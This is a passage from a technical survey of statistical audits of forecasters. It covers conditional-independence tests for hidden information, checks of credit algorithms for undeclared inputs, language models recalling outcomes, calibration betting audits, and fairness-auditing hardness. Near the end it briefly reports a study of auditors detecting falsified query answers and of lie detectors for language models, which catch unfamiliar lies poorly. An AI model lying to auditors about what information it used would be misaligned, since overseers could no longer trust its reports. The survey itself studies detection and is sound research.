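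Alur and colleagues also simulated a case in which the test fails badly. Three features each ranged from 0 to 10, and the outcome and the forecast were each the sum of the features plus separate noise, so the forecast contained no hidden information. With 500 cases, false alarms rose steeply as more pairs were used, and when every case was paired, the test falsely detected hidden information in all 50 simulations. In a poorly matched pair, the case with the larger sum tends to have both the larger outcome and the larger forecast, so swapping the forecasts raises the error.

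Using only the closest pairs reduces this risk but makes hidden information harder to detect. In another simulation, the two cases in each pair had identical records but different outcomes, and the forecaster matched forecasts to outcomes correctly in 70% of pairs. The test detected this about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40.

The guarantee for large samples rests on an assumption of smoothness, which is that similar records lead to similar forecasts. Formally, for features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, there must be a constant C such that

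Q(ŷ | x) / Q(ŷ | x′) ≤ 1 + C × (distance between x and x′)

for every forecast and every two records. Under this assumption, the false-alarm rate approaches α or less as the numbers of cases and shuffles grow, for a suitable choice of L. Outcomes may depend on the record in any way at all. But in the proof, L has to grow more slowly than n^(1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. With nine features and 10,000 cases, n^(1/d) is only 2.8. The theorem therefore gives little support for using hundreds of imperfect pairs.

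A newer result is more encouraging. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, bounded the extra false alarms from this kind of swapping by a sum over the pairs. For yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes, each pair contributes

4 × (difference in forecast probability) × (difference in outcome probability)

A mismatch therefore raises the false-alarm rate only if it affects both the forecast and the outcome. If both probabilities differ by 0.01 in each of 100 pairs, the extra false-alarm rate is at most 0.04, compared with 0.63 under the earlier bound. Only one of the two, the forecasts or the outcomes, needs to vary smoothly enough with the record.

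Chen and colleagues also calculated how much power the test loses by using pairs. They compared it with the best possible test, which requires knowing all the relevant distributions, in a model where X and a hidden U both affect the two variables. When the dependence is weak, pairs keep about 0.71 of the best test's signal-to-noise ratio, so the auditor needs about twice as many cases to detect the same effect. Groups of ten would keep 0.95, but their records are less alike, which brings back the risk of false alarms.

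### Why no test works for every distribution

Every test of conditional independence needs some assumption about how the data are distributed. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if a test keeps false alarms at or below α for all continuous distributions in which conditional independence holds, it can't detect any continuous departure from conditional independence with a probability above α. Such a test does no better than rejecting at random with probability α. This is true at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

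*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the record is one number with unlimited decimal places, and the forecast and the outcome each equal its thirtieth decimal digit plus separate noise. The record contains everything the forecast and outcome share, so conditional independence holds. But nobody would know to look at the thirtieth digit, so the two will look strongly related in a way the record doesn't explain.

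The proof uses the same trick. For any forecaster who has hidden information, we can write a rounded version of each forecast into the far decimal places of the record. The data barely change, but the record now determines the forecast, so conditional independence holds. A test that detects the hidden information in the original data will also reject conditional independence in the altered data, which is a false alarm.

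This problem doesn't arise when testing for ordinary independence, because there is no record to hold fixed and an auditor can shuffle all the forecasts. It also doesn't arise when the record has only a few possible values, because the auditor can run a separate test for each value. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that the difficulty depends on how often two cases share a record, so a record made up of many yes-or-no items can be as difficult as a continuous one.

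Auditors can get around the impossibility result in several ways, each of which rules out some of the distributions that cause the trouble:

| Assumption | What the auditor can then do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Many cases share exactly the same record | Swap forecasts between identical records | Detailed records rarely repeat |
| The distribution of forecasts for each record is known | Draw new forecasts from it and compare | It is seldom known for a human |
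| Similar records lead to similar forecasts or outcomes | Swap forecasts between similar records | Close matches are rare with many features |
| Forecasts never tend to fall as the recorded features rise | Swap within pairs in which one record is higher | The assumption may be false |
| Regressions on the record are accurate | Compare what the regressions leave unexplained | Errors in the regressions can look like hidden information |

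An auditor can make records identical by rounding them, but this changes the hypothesis being tested. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, for example, puts haemoglobin on a six-point scale. If X contains only the value on that scale, a physician who has seen the exact reading has hidden information as the test defines it, even though the reading is in the hospital's files.

*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) uses the fourth, newer assumption in the table. It pairs cases so that one record is at least as high as the other on every feature. Suppose that higher recorded risk factors never make physicians less likely to admit a patient. The auditor pairs a lower-risk patient who came to harm with a higher-risk patient who did not. Without hidden information, physicians should admit the higher-risk patient at least as often. If they keep admitting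 the lower-risk patient instead, they probably know something that isn't in the records. Imperfect matching now makes the test less likely to reject, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below α in samples of any size. The paper's p-value counts ties in full, which would give 7/64 in the six-pair example.

### Tests based on prediction

Shah and Peters proposed a test of their own, the generalised covariance measure, which replaces matching with prediction. The auditor fits one regression that predicts the outcome from the record and another that predicts the forecast from the record, using any method, including machine learning. For each case, the auditor multiplies the two residuals. The test statistic is

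T = √n × (average product) / (standard deviation of the products)

Without hidden information, T follows roughly a standard normal distribution in large samples, so values beyond about ±2 are evidence against conditional independence. The test resembles testing C in the lens model, but uses flexible regressions instead of linear ones.

The main requirement is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors is much smaller than 1/n. With 1,000 cases, if each regression estimates the true averages with a mean squared error of 0.01, the product is 0.0001, a tenth of 1/n. One good regression can partly make up for a poor one, as in the bound of Chen and colleagues.

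Close matches become hard to find when there are many features, but this approach can still work if the regressions do. It also estimates the two quantities a builder needs, the best forecast from the record and the forecaster's average forecast. But it measures the average covariance given X, so it can miss the same hidden information that ExpertTest misses with squared error.

Kernel tests can avoid this. They use a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two cases are, and with a suitable kernel they can detect dependence that is positive for some cases and negative for others. As He and colleagues showed, the generalised covariance measure is nearly equivalent to a kernel test that treats all cases as equally similar. In their simulations, detecting dependence that changed sign relied heavily on choosing a kernel that matched how quickly the sign changed.

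Choosing the kernel that gives the strongest signal makes the test more sensitive, but the test can then also pick up patterns that are only errors in the regressions. In two simulated scenarios, He and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 21% and 10%, where 5% is the usual target. Collecting more test cases makes false alarms more likely if the regressions stay the same, because with a larger sample the test can detect even a small regression error.

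Two papers propose ways to reduce these false alarms, though both methods still require assumptions. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) introduces a kernel test for data that arrive over time. The test controls false alarms for a limited period if its estimates are accurate enough, and it generally controlled them better than earlier methods on the benchmarks. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) describes a correction that brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target in a simulation with 200 cases and ten features, with some loss of power.

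A more familiar method is to train one model on the record alone and another on the record and the forecast, then see which predicts new cases better. Alur and colleagues mention this as a complement to their test, but note that most learning algorithms don't give p-values that are as easy to interpret. The method also gives a builder a usable predictor. However, as with the encompassing regression, the forecast may help only because the first model uses the record poorly. The comparison can also miss real information if the second model is badly fitted.

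### Failing to reject

A large p-value is evidence that a forecaster has no hidden information only if the test had a good chance of detecting it. If there are 25 relevant pairs and the forecaster orders 60% of them correctly, a binomial calculation shows that ExpertTest at the 5% level would detect the hidden information only about 27% of the time. In simulations by Alur and colleagues with 150 relevant pairs, the test detected a forecaster of about this skill roughly 80% of the time. An auditor who reports a failure to reject should therefore also report the number of relevant pairs.

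Adding features to the record makes detection harder even if the forecaster's information stays the same. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, reports that most tests lose power sharply as the number of features held fixed grows. The precision of a partial correlation, which C measures, depends on the number of cases minus the number of features minus three, which is only 7 with 50 cases and 40 features.

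A test on the closest pairs can also miss a physician's extra knowledge if that knowledge matters mainly for patients with unusual records, because those patients may have no close match.

A forecast may omit what the forecaster knows. A physician may have a good idea of how much danger each patient is in, but a decision to admit or discharge records only a yes or no. If the physician admits nearly everyone to be safe, few pairs contain two different decisions, and the test has little power to detect what the physician knows. Some forecasters may also conceal information deliberately. A failure to reject applies only to the forecasts the auditor has, and Alur and colleagues warn against treating their test's results as a recommendation to automate.

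## Testing an algorithm for undeclared information

Suppose a lender tells its regulator that its credit algorithm uses nine variables, including income, existing debt and years at the current address. An auditor can check this claim. In the notation used earlier for physicians, X is now the nine declared variables, Ŷ is the algorithm's estimate of an applicant's risk, and Y is whether the applicant defaults.

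A hospital cares whether its physicians have useful information. A regulator is likely to want to know more, because it may object even to undeclared data that are useless.

### Identical applications with different estimates

The simplest check is whether two applicants with the same nine entries ever receive different estimates. The auditor needs only inputs and outputs, and doesn't have to wait to see who defaults. A difference shows that something besides the nine variables affects the output, but the cause may be harmless, such as an update to the algorithm between the two applications or a random component in it.

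The random component can be large in language models. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether cancer trials would run to completion, putting the same 150 questions to each model six times. The forecasts typically varied by about 2 percentage points, but those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials.

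Finding no differences isn't conclusive either, because the sample may contain few identical applications.

The swapping test then checks whether the differences predict default. Random variation doesn't, so rejecting the null hypothesis suggests real hidden information. The test needs outcomes, but a lender observes defaults only among the people it lends to. If two identical applicants receive different decisions, one of them was refused and has no known outcome, so the test can't detect anything from approvals and refusals alone. The auditor needs the numerical estimates, which can differ between two approved applicants.

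Undeclared data can also do harm without predicting anything. Suppose the algorithm adds a penalty for applicants born abroad, although birthplace is unrelated to default among people with the same nine entries. Like the football results that affected judges' sentences, the penalty influences the forecast but has no bearing on the outcome, so Y ⟂ Ŷ | X still holds. To detect it, the auditor needs a protected attribute, A, which here is birthplace, and tests

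Ŷ ⟂ A | X

This third check doesn't use outcomes, so it can include applicants the lender refused. But it requires A, which the lender may never have collected.

The three checks give different results for different algorithms:

| What the algorithm uses besides the nine variables | Do estimates differ between identical applications? | Do the differences predict default? | Do they track birthplace? |
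|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| A random number | Yes | No | No |
| Bank transactions, which predict default | Yes | Yes | Only if transactions differ by birthplace |
| Birthplace, which does not predict default | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these tests detects discrimination through the declared variables. Years at the current address may be a good indicator of recent immigration, and an algorithm that gives it heavy weight can disadvantage immigrants while using only the nine variables. Holding X fixed removes this effect along with the legitimate effects.

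*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes CONDOR, a test of the third kind for rankings whose formula the auditor cannot see. CONDOR uses the observed features to predict both the ranking and the protected attribute, and removes the predicted part of each. It then measures the association between what is left of the two using distance correlation, which can detect non-linear as well as linear relationships.

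Ferrara's thesis offers a different method for detecting discrimination through declared variables. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from those contributions. If the second model predicts better than chance, the algorithm treats the groups differently, even if both groups have the same approval rate. An algorithm that uses only the nine declared variables can fail this test, so a failure does not contradict the lender's declaration.

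Ferrara also warns that dividing people by race, gender and age together leaves few in each group, so common fairness measures show differences that are only noise. Ferrara uses separate statistical methods for large and small groups and calculates the smallest disparity an auditor could detect in a group of a given size. Searching all possible groups for the worst-treated one is harder, and Kearns and colleagues proved it equivalent to a learning problem.

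### Sharp cut-offs

The large-sample guarantee for imperfect matches assumes that similar records lead to similar forecasts. Alur and colleagues meant this to describe human experts, who do not distinguish finely between nearly identical cases, whereas algorithms often do.

Suppose the lender uses only credit scores, labelling applicants with scores below 600 as high risk and everyone else as low risk. During a trial period it lends to all applicants, so it learns every outcome. If the auditor pairs applicants with identical scores, their labels always match, so every shuffled dataset ties with the real one and the p-value is about 0.5, however many pairs there are. The algorithm correctly passes, but the auditor could have reached the same conclusion from the labels alone.

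If exact matches are scarce, the auditor may pair applicants who scored 599 with applicants who scored 601. In each pair, one applicant is then certain to have the high-risk label and the other is certain not to, so the discrepancy ε takes its largest possible value, 1/2, and the false-alarm bound no longer gives any protection.

Say that 20% of applicants with a score of 599 default, and 19% of those with 601. The probability that only the first applicant in a pair defaults is 0.20 × 0.81 = 0.162, and the probability that only the second does is 0.19 × 0.80 = 0.152. Among pairs with two different outcomes, the labels are therefore right 51.6% of the time. An auditor who treats the two scores as equal will attribute this small advantage to hidden information. For a test at the 5% level, a normal approximation gives these false-alarm rates:

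| Scores in each pair | Default rates | Number of pairs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599 and 601 | 20% and 19% | 100 | 7% |
| 599 and 601 | 20% and 19% | 1,000 | 14% |
| 599 and 601 | 20% and 19% | 10,000 | 56% |
| 580 and 620 | 30% and 12% | 100 | Over 90% |

Adding applicants with scores far from 600 does not help, because only pairs with one score on each side of the cut-off affect the result, and the smoothness assumption fails at the cut-off. A person applying roughly the same rule would sometimes label a 601 as high risk and a 599 as low risk, and these reversals would make the two cases nearly interchangeable.

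An auditor of an algorithm should therefore check the relevant pairs one by one and drop those whose declared inputs differ. The method of Hore and colleagues also avoids these false alarms. It assumes only that forecasts never fall as the inputs rise, and a cut-off rule satisfies that assumption.

### Language models that recall the outcome

Researchers often test language models as forecasters on past events because the outcomes are available. But a model's training text may include reports of those outcomes, in which case the hidden information is the answer. Economists call this look-ahead bias, and it makes a model look better than it will be on future events.

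A test of conditional independence can't distinguish a language model's memory of an outcome from its general knowledge. If X is the text of the prompt, the model will also draw on knowledge from its training, such as which types of cancer drug tend to fail. Such knowledge and a remembered outcome both give the forecast information about the outcome that isn't in X, but only the general knowledge will help with next year's trials.

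Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall separately. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose training data end in December 2023, and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model classified each headline as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. In a separate prompt, it received only the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date of the next trading day, and had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A confident answer to this prompt can come only from training. The measure of recall is

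LAP = P(up) + P(down)

where LAP stands for "lookahead propensity" and the probabilities are those that the model assigns to each answer. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and that date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

Gao and colleagues then fitted the regression

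return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

with adjustments for company and date. If recall contaminates the forecasts, they should work better when LAP is high, and β₃ should be positive. It was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64. A one-step change in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. They found a similar but statistically weaker pattern when the model predicted companies' investment from 106,994 transcripts of calls with investors.

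LAP stayed below 0.0001 for 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's training data ended. The forecasts still predicted returns, so recall did not account for all of the model's skill. β₃ was no longer significant, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation of look-ahead bias, but this evidence is weak because a regression can't estimate β₃ precisely when LAP hardly varies. The 2024 data also can't rule out that widely reported events are both easier to recall and more closely tied to share prices, which would make headlines predict returns better on high-LAP days even without contamination.

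The test can also miss heavy contamination. In the paper's model, a contaminated forecast equals the best honest forecast plus a fraction of the surprise, the part of the outcome that could not be predicted from the prompt. The slope, which is the change in outcome that goes with an extra unit of forecast, is one when that fraction is zero and also when it is one, because the forecast then equals the outcome. The slope is higher only in between, so the test relies on the assumption that the slope does not fall as recall rises.

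Fezzi studied 675 phase 3 cancer trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and found a leak in the declared inputs as well as recall. The measure of skill is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The leak came from the number of patients. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one, which for a stopped trial is the number enrolled before it stopped. A conventional machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.716 with this field and 0.556 without it. An auditor who held the current inputs fixed would miss the leak, because the information is already in X. The auditor needs the inputs as they stood before the outcome, which Fezzi recovered from the registry's version history. The planned number alone had an AUC of only 0.455.

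To measure recall, Fezzi gave the language models each trial's design, without its title or size, and asked for its registry number. Nobody can work out an eight-digit number from a trial's design, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the trial was in the training text. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was no use, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of the trials.

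| Model | Trials identified by exact number | AUC on the 675 trials | AUC on 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.716 | 0.574 |

Both AUC columns leave out the number of patients. The registry first listed the later trials as completed or terminated on or after 1 December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data end. All four models did worse on the later trials, where the results for Gemini and DeepSeek are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some of the drop may reflect differences between the two sets of trials. The conventional model's AUC barely changed, at 0.566, but it was already too low to be a good guide to how hard the later trials were.

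The later set has to be chosen by when the outcomes occurred, not by when they were published. When Fezzi instead sorted the 675 trials by the date their results appeared, even the trials in the newest group had all finished collecting their main data before the end of Claude's training data. Claude could identify 66% of the trials in that group.

Claude's training data end in June 2026, six months after GPT-5.5's. If recall explained Claude's higher score, its lead should be largest on the 93 trials that became final between the two dates. The lead was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on 43 trials that neither model could have seen. Recall therefore probably doesn't explain Claude's lead, although the 0.24 estimate is imprecise because only nine of the 43 trials stopped early. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and adds a benchmark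 portfolio built entirely from currency returns the model recalls.

Incorrect recall can also make forecasts worse. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four models on 1,300 past questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They compared each forecast with the model's recall of the ten most similar past questions. One more false memory among the ten, in place of a partly correct one, was associated with a squared error about 0.02 higher. One more missing memory was associated with an increase of only 0.007. The study is observational, so gaps in a model's training data might explain both the false memories and the poor forecasts.

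### When the auditor sees less than the forecaster

Regulators often have less data than the companies they audit. In a test for undeclared information, this can make an honest company look dishonest. If the lender uses exactly its nine declared variables but the auditor has only seven of them, the lender's estimates will contain information that the seven lack, and the test may reject the lender's true claim that it used only the declared variables.

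Having less information has the opposite effect in an audit of calibration, which checks whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) studied quantile forecasts, which shops can use to decide how much stock to order. Sales should be at or below a 70% quantile forecast with probability 0.7. Let Z be 0.3 when they are and −0.7 when they are not. If the forecasts are calibrated relative to what the auditor knows beforehand, Z averages zero given that knowledge.

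The auditor tests this by placing imaginary bets. The auditor starts with wealth of 1, chooses a stake λ before each outcome, and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λZ afterwards. The stake must be small enough that wealth can't become negative. If the forecasts are calibrated, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check the results every day and stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

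Suppose a shop holds promotions on a random third of days. Sales stay within the forecast on 50% of promotion days and 80% of other days, so the overall rate is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 80% = 70%, as it should be. An auditor who doesn't know when the promotions are cannot expect to profit from any betting strategy, and has at most a 5% chance of ever detecting the problem. An auditor with the promotion calendar can bet that sales will exceed the forecast on promotion days and stay within it on other days. With the best stakes, −0.95 and 0.48, the auditor's wealth grows by nearly 5% a day on average and reaches 20 in about 65 days.

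Antonov and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The miscalibration a less informed auditor sees is an average of what a better informed auditor would see, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The less informed auditor raises false alarms no more often than the better informed one, but may be unable to detect real problems.

They found a similar pattern in the forecasts of Chronos-2, a popular forecasting model, for 1,115 shops in the Rossmann chain. At quantiles near the middle, audits that ignored all features of the day seldom found a problem, while audits that considered promotions or Saturdays found one much more often. Chronos-2 had the promotion data as an input, so the audits showed that it used available information poorly, not that it lacked information. Audits that used more features did not always reject the forecasts more often, because an auditor who bets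 on only the most relevant feature may detect the problem sooner.

The basic test can give false alarms when sales are small whole numbers, because there may be no number that sales stay at or below exactly 70% of the time. Antonov and colleagues provide a two-sided version that corrects this.

### Access to the algorithm

An auditor with enough access to the algorithm may not need a statistical test. If the lender provides a working copy, the auditor can enter the nine recorded variables for past applicants and compare the outputs with the estimates the lender used. If they all match, the nine variables are sufficient to reproduce the estimates for those applicants.

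An auditor needs records of real decisions as well as test applications. If the application form has nine fields, decisions on test applications are based only on those nine, even if the lender looks up other data about real applicants by name or address.

The lender could falsify the copy or the records. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who sometimes answers an auditor's query with the output for a different input. They built 1,500 small classifiers and trained neural networks to detect the substituted answers. Detectors given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding access to the classifier's internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more.

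Internal access helped much less with estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large. An auditor checking whether the lender's estimates track birthplace may therefore gain more from a larger file of decisions than from access to the algorithm's internals, provided the file is genuine.

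An auditor might also ask a language model what information it used, but would then need to know whether the answer was true. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other types.

Fezzi's test for recall requires only the model's replies. Gao and colleagues' test also requires the model's probabilities for the first word of each answer, which researchers can read from open models and from commercial services that report them. To confirm that a forecaster has skill beyond recall, an auditor also needs to know when the training data end. DeepSeek does not publish this date for V4.1 Flash, so only events after the model's release are certain to be absent from its training data.

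## The proof that auditing for unfairness is equivalent to learning

Alur and colleagues conjectured a tight connection between detecting hidden information and building better predictors. Their precedent was a theorem about fairness. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding a group of people whom an algorithm treats differently is computationally equivalent to learning to predict the algorithm's decisions.

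The fairness auditor has a file of past cases, with each person's protected attributes (such as race and gender), the outcome and the algorithm's decision. The algorithm may also use inputs that the auditor does not see and may not know exist, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought. An auditor looking for hidden information similarly has X, Y and Ŷ on file but not U.

### Unfairness across many groups

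Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness towards a group as its size times its disparity:

P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)|

Here P(g) is the group's share of the population, and D = 1 means the algorithm accepts the person. Weighting by group size keeps the auditor from focusing on tiny groups, whose acceptance rates are hard to estimate. The product equals the absolute value of the covariance between group membership and the decision.

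Suppose that a population is half black and half white, that each half is evenly split between men and women, and that an algorithm accepts exactly the black men and the white women. An auditor who checks race and gender separately finds nothing wrong:

| Group | Share of population | Acceptance rate | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Women | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Black women | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
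| Black men and white women together | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |

*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a court case of this kind. Five Black women sued General Motors over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The evidence showed no discrimination against women as a whole, and the court refused to let the five sue on behalf of Black women specifically. The judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

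The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give about a billion ways to choose which ones to combine. The main obstacle is the time it takes to check every group. Data is less of a problem, because the sample needed to estimate every group's acceptance rate grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups.

The auditor also can't demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect algorithm is unfair to the group consisting of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a collection of groups in advance. It might contain every group defined by a combination of attributes, or every "halfspace", which is a group of people for whom some weighted sum of the attributes exceeds a threshold.

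An auditor can use the same method to compare false positive rates across groups. If the algorithm flags likely defaulters, the auditor looks only at the applicants who repaid and checks whether the algorithm flagged some groups of them more often than others.

### Weak agnostic learning

A learning algorithm receives cases with yes-or-no labels and a class of rules that might predict them. It solves the weak agnostic learning problem if, whenever some rule in the class is right at least 50% + ε of the time, it finds a rule that is right at least 50% + ε′ of the time. The margin ε′ may be smaller than ε. The algorithm must succeed with high probability, and its running time must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε′.

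The problem is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule in the class is fully correct, and "weak" because the learner only has to find a rule slightly better than chance.

### From groups to rules and back

Suppose an algorithm accepts half of all applicants. A group that makes up a share s of them has an acceptance rate of 1/2 − d, so the unfairness is sd. Now suppose we predict that the algorithm rejects everyone in the group and accepts everyone else.

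Within the group, this rule is right for s(1/2 + d) of the population. Outside it, the rule is right about everyone the algorithm accepted, and they make up 1/2 − s(1/2 − d). Adding the two gives

accuracy = 1/2 + 2sd

or one half plus twice the unfairness. In the example, the rule "reject black women and accept everyone else" should be right 75% of the time, and it is, since it fails only for white men. If the algorithm accepts a group more often than average, the reversed rule works equally well.

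Conversely, the equation implies that if a rule predicts the decisions with an accuracy of 1/2 + a, the people it marks for acceptance form a group with an unfairness of a/2. The people it marks for rejection also form such a group, because a group and its complement always have the same unfairness.

An auditor can therefore run a learning algorithm with the decisions as labels and the protected attributes as inputs. Suppose the algorithm finds a rule that is right 54% of the time whenever the class contains one that is right 60% of the time. The auditor will then find a group whose unfairness is at least 0.02 whenever the collection contains one whose unfairness is at least 0.05.

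To learn with an auditing method, we treat the labels as an algorithm's decisions and ask the method for an unfair group. The method can't tell the labels from real decisions, because an algorithm using inputs the method doesn't see could have produced any set of labels. If the method finds a group with an unfairness of 0.02 whenever there is one with 0.05, then either membership or non-membership of the group it finds predicts the labels correctly 54% of the time.

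Kearns and colleagues proved both directions with inequalities that are looser than this equation, guaranteeing an accuracy of only 62.5% in the example. Hsu and colleagues derived the exact relationship and also removed the original theorem's assumption that the algorithm accepts half of all applicants. If it accepts 90%, predicting that everyone is accepted is right 90% of the time but doesn't single out any group. Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only groups of the same size. Among those, unfairness depends only on how often membership matches the decision, whatever the acceptance rate. The auditor repeats the search for a range of sizes.

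### Hardness and heuristics

Researchers in learning theory had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes of rules. Auditing is equivalent to it, so auditing is hard for them too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no auditing method runs in polynomial time on every dataset if the groups are defined by combinations of attributes or by halfspaces.

This applies to the worst case. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often learn well in practice on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues' equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so if one of these methods can predict the decisions in a dataset, it can also audit that dataset for unfairness.

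Kearns and colleagues used this to train fair classifiers as well as to audit them. They set up a game in which an auditor looks for the group with the largest disparity in false positives, and a learner looks for an accurate classifier that avoids the disparities found so far. One version provably reaches a near-optimal solution in a polynomial number of steps if both players can solve their learning problems. A simpler version has a weaker guarantee but takes less computation per step. They tested the simpler version on a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes and linear regression in place of a perfect learner. The resulting classifiers were still useful and had roughly equal false positive rates across halfspace groups.

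When a heuristic finds an unfair group, anyone can verify the finding by checking that group's acceptance rate. But finding nothing doesn't show that no unfair group exists, because the heuristic may have failed to learn. Hsu and colleagues point out that linear regression isn't guaranteed to find an unfair halfspace when there is one.

They also asked whether well-behaved data would make the problem easier. For attributes that follow a normal distribution, they found a polynomial-time method that gets as close as desired to the most unfair group, but only for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. For halfspaces in general, the problem remains hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, even if the method only has to report whether an unfair group exists.

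### Multicalibration

An audit can find a group that a forecast treats unfairly without showing how to improve the forecast. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster who gives a daily chance of rain of 80% in one city and 20% in another. Over ten days it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, exactly as predicted. Yet on the dry days, the forecast was 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. An audit that compares errors on dry days will find a large disparity, although nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

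Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a different standard, multicalibration. Forecasts are multicalibrated if, within every group in a large collection, cases given the same forecast have an average outcome close to that forecast. Forecasters can use any violation to improve their forecasts.

To produce such forecasts, we can start by giving everyone a 50% chance. We then look for people in a group who share a forecast that clearly differs from their true rate, change their forecast to that rate, and repeat until no such case is left. If these people make up a share s of the population and their forecasts are wrong by d on average, the change lowers the mean squared error by sd².

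This limits the number of corrections. Suppose we correct only errors of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1% of people. Each correction then lowers the squared error by at least 0.0001. The squared error of the starting forecasts can be at most 0.25 higher than that of the true probabilities, so, ignoring sampling error, there can be at most 2,500 corrections.

The slow part is again the search for a group, which a weak agnostic learner can do. The label is the forecast minus the outcome for people with a given forecast, and zero for everyone else. If the forecasts are too high for some group, membership of that group correlates with the labels, and the learner will find a rule that also correlates with them. Even if the rule doesn't match any group in the collection, moving each forecast slightly in the direction opposite to the rule's output lowers the error.

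Multicalibration also solves the learning problem. Suppose we fit a multicalibrated predictor to labels of +1 and −1. If most labels in some group are positive, the predictions for that group must be positive on average. Calibration ensures that labels are mostly positive where predictions are positive and mostly negative where they are negative, so the sign of the prediction is right more often than chance.

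The calibration requirement matters because a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, can hold even when the predictions are uninformative. Multiaccuracy requires only that forecasts be right on average in each group. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) constructs a multiaccurate predictor for which the outcome is a fair coin toss whatever the prediction. In general, a multiaccurate predictor yields a better-than-chance rule only if some rule in the class is right more than 75% of the time.

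*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves a similar equivalence for forecasts with many possible labels. An image classifier may be calibrated for cats and for dogs separately but still be wrong about how often a picture shows one or the other. The auditor has to return a "witness", a function of the forecasts that correlates with the errors. The forecaster can then use the witness to correct the forecasts without raising their squared error.

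If the audit uses sharp cut-offs, such as counting only pictures with at least a 70% chance of showing an animal, finding a witness is as hard as learning halfspaces. Gopalan and colleagues showed that replacing the cut-offs with weights that change gradually makes it possible to find a witness in polynomial time for any fixed level of precision.

### A derivation for hidden information

These theorems don't cover hidden information in a human's forecasts, but a short derivation gives a similar equivalence for squared error. Let h(X) be an algorithm's forecast, and let R = Y − h(X) be the part of the outcome it misses. Let c(X, Ŷ) be a function of the record and the human's forecast that always lies between −1 and 1. Call the average product of c and R δ, and suppose it is positive. (If it is negative, use −c.)

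Now add δc to the algorithm's forecast. The new mean squared error is

E[(R − δc)²] = E[R²] − 2δE[cR] + δ²E[c²]

Since E[cR] = δ and E[c²] is at most 1, the error falls by at least δ².

For the converse, suppose that some predictor g(X, Ŷ) has a mean squared error lower than that of h by an amount η. Because Y − g = R − (g − h), we have

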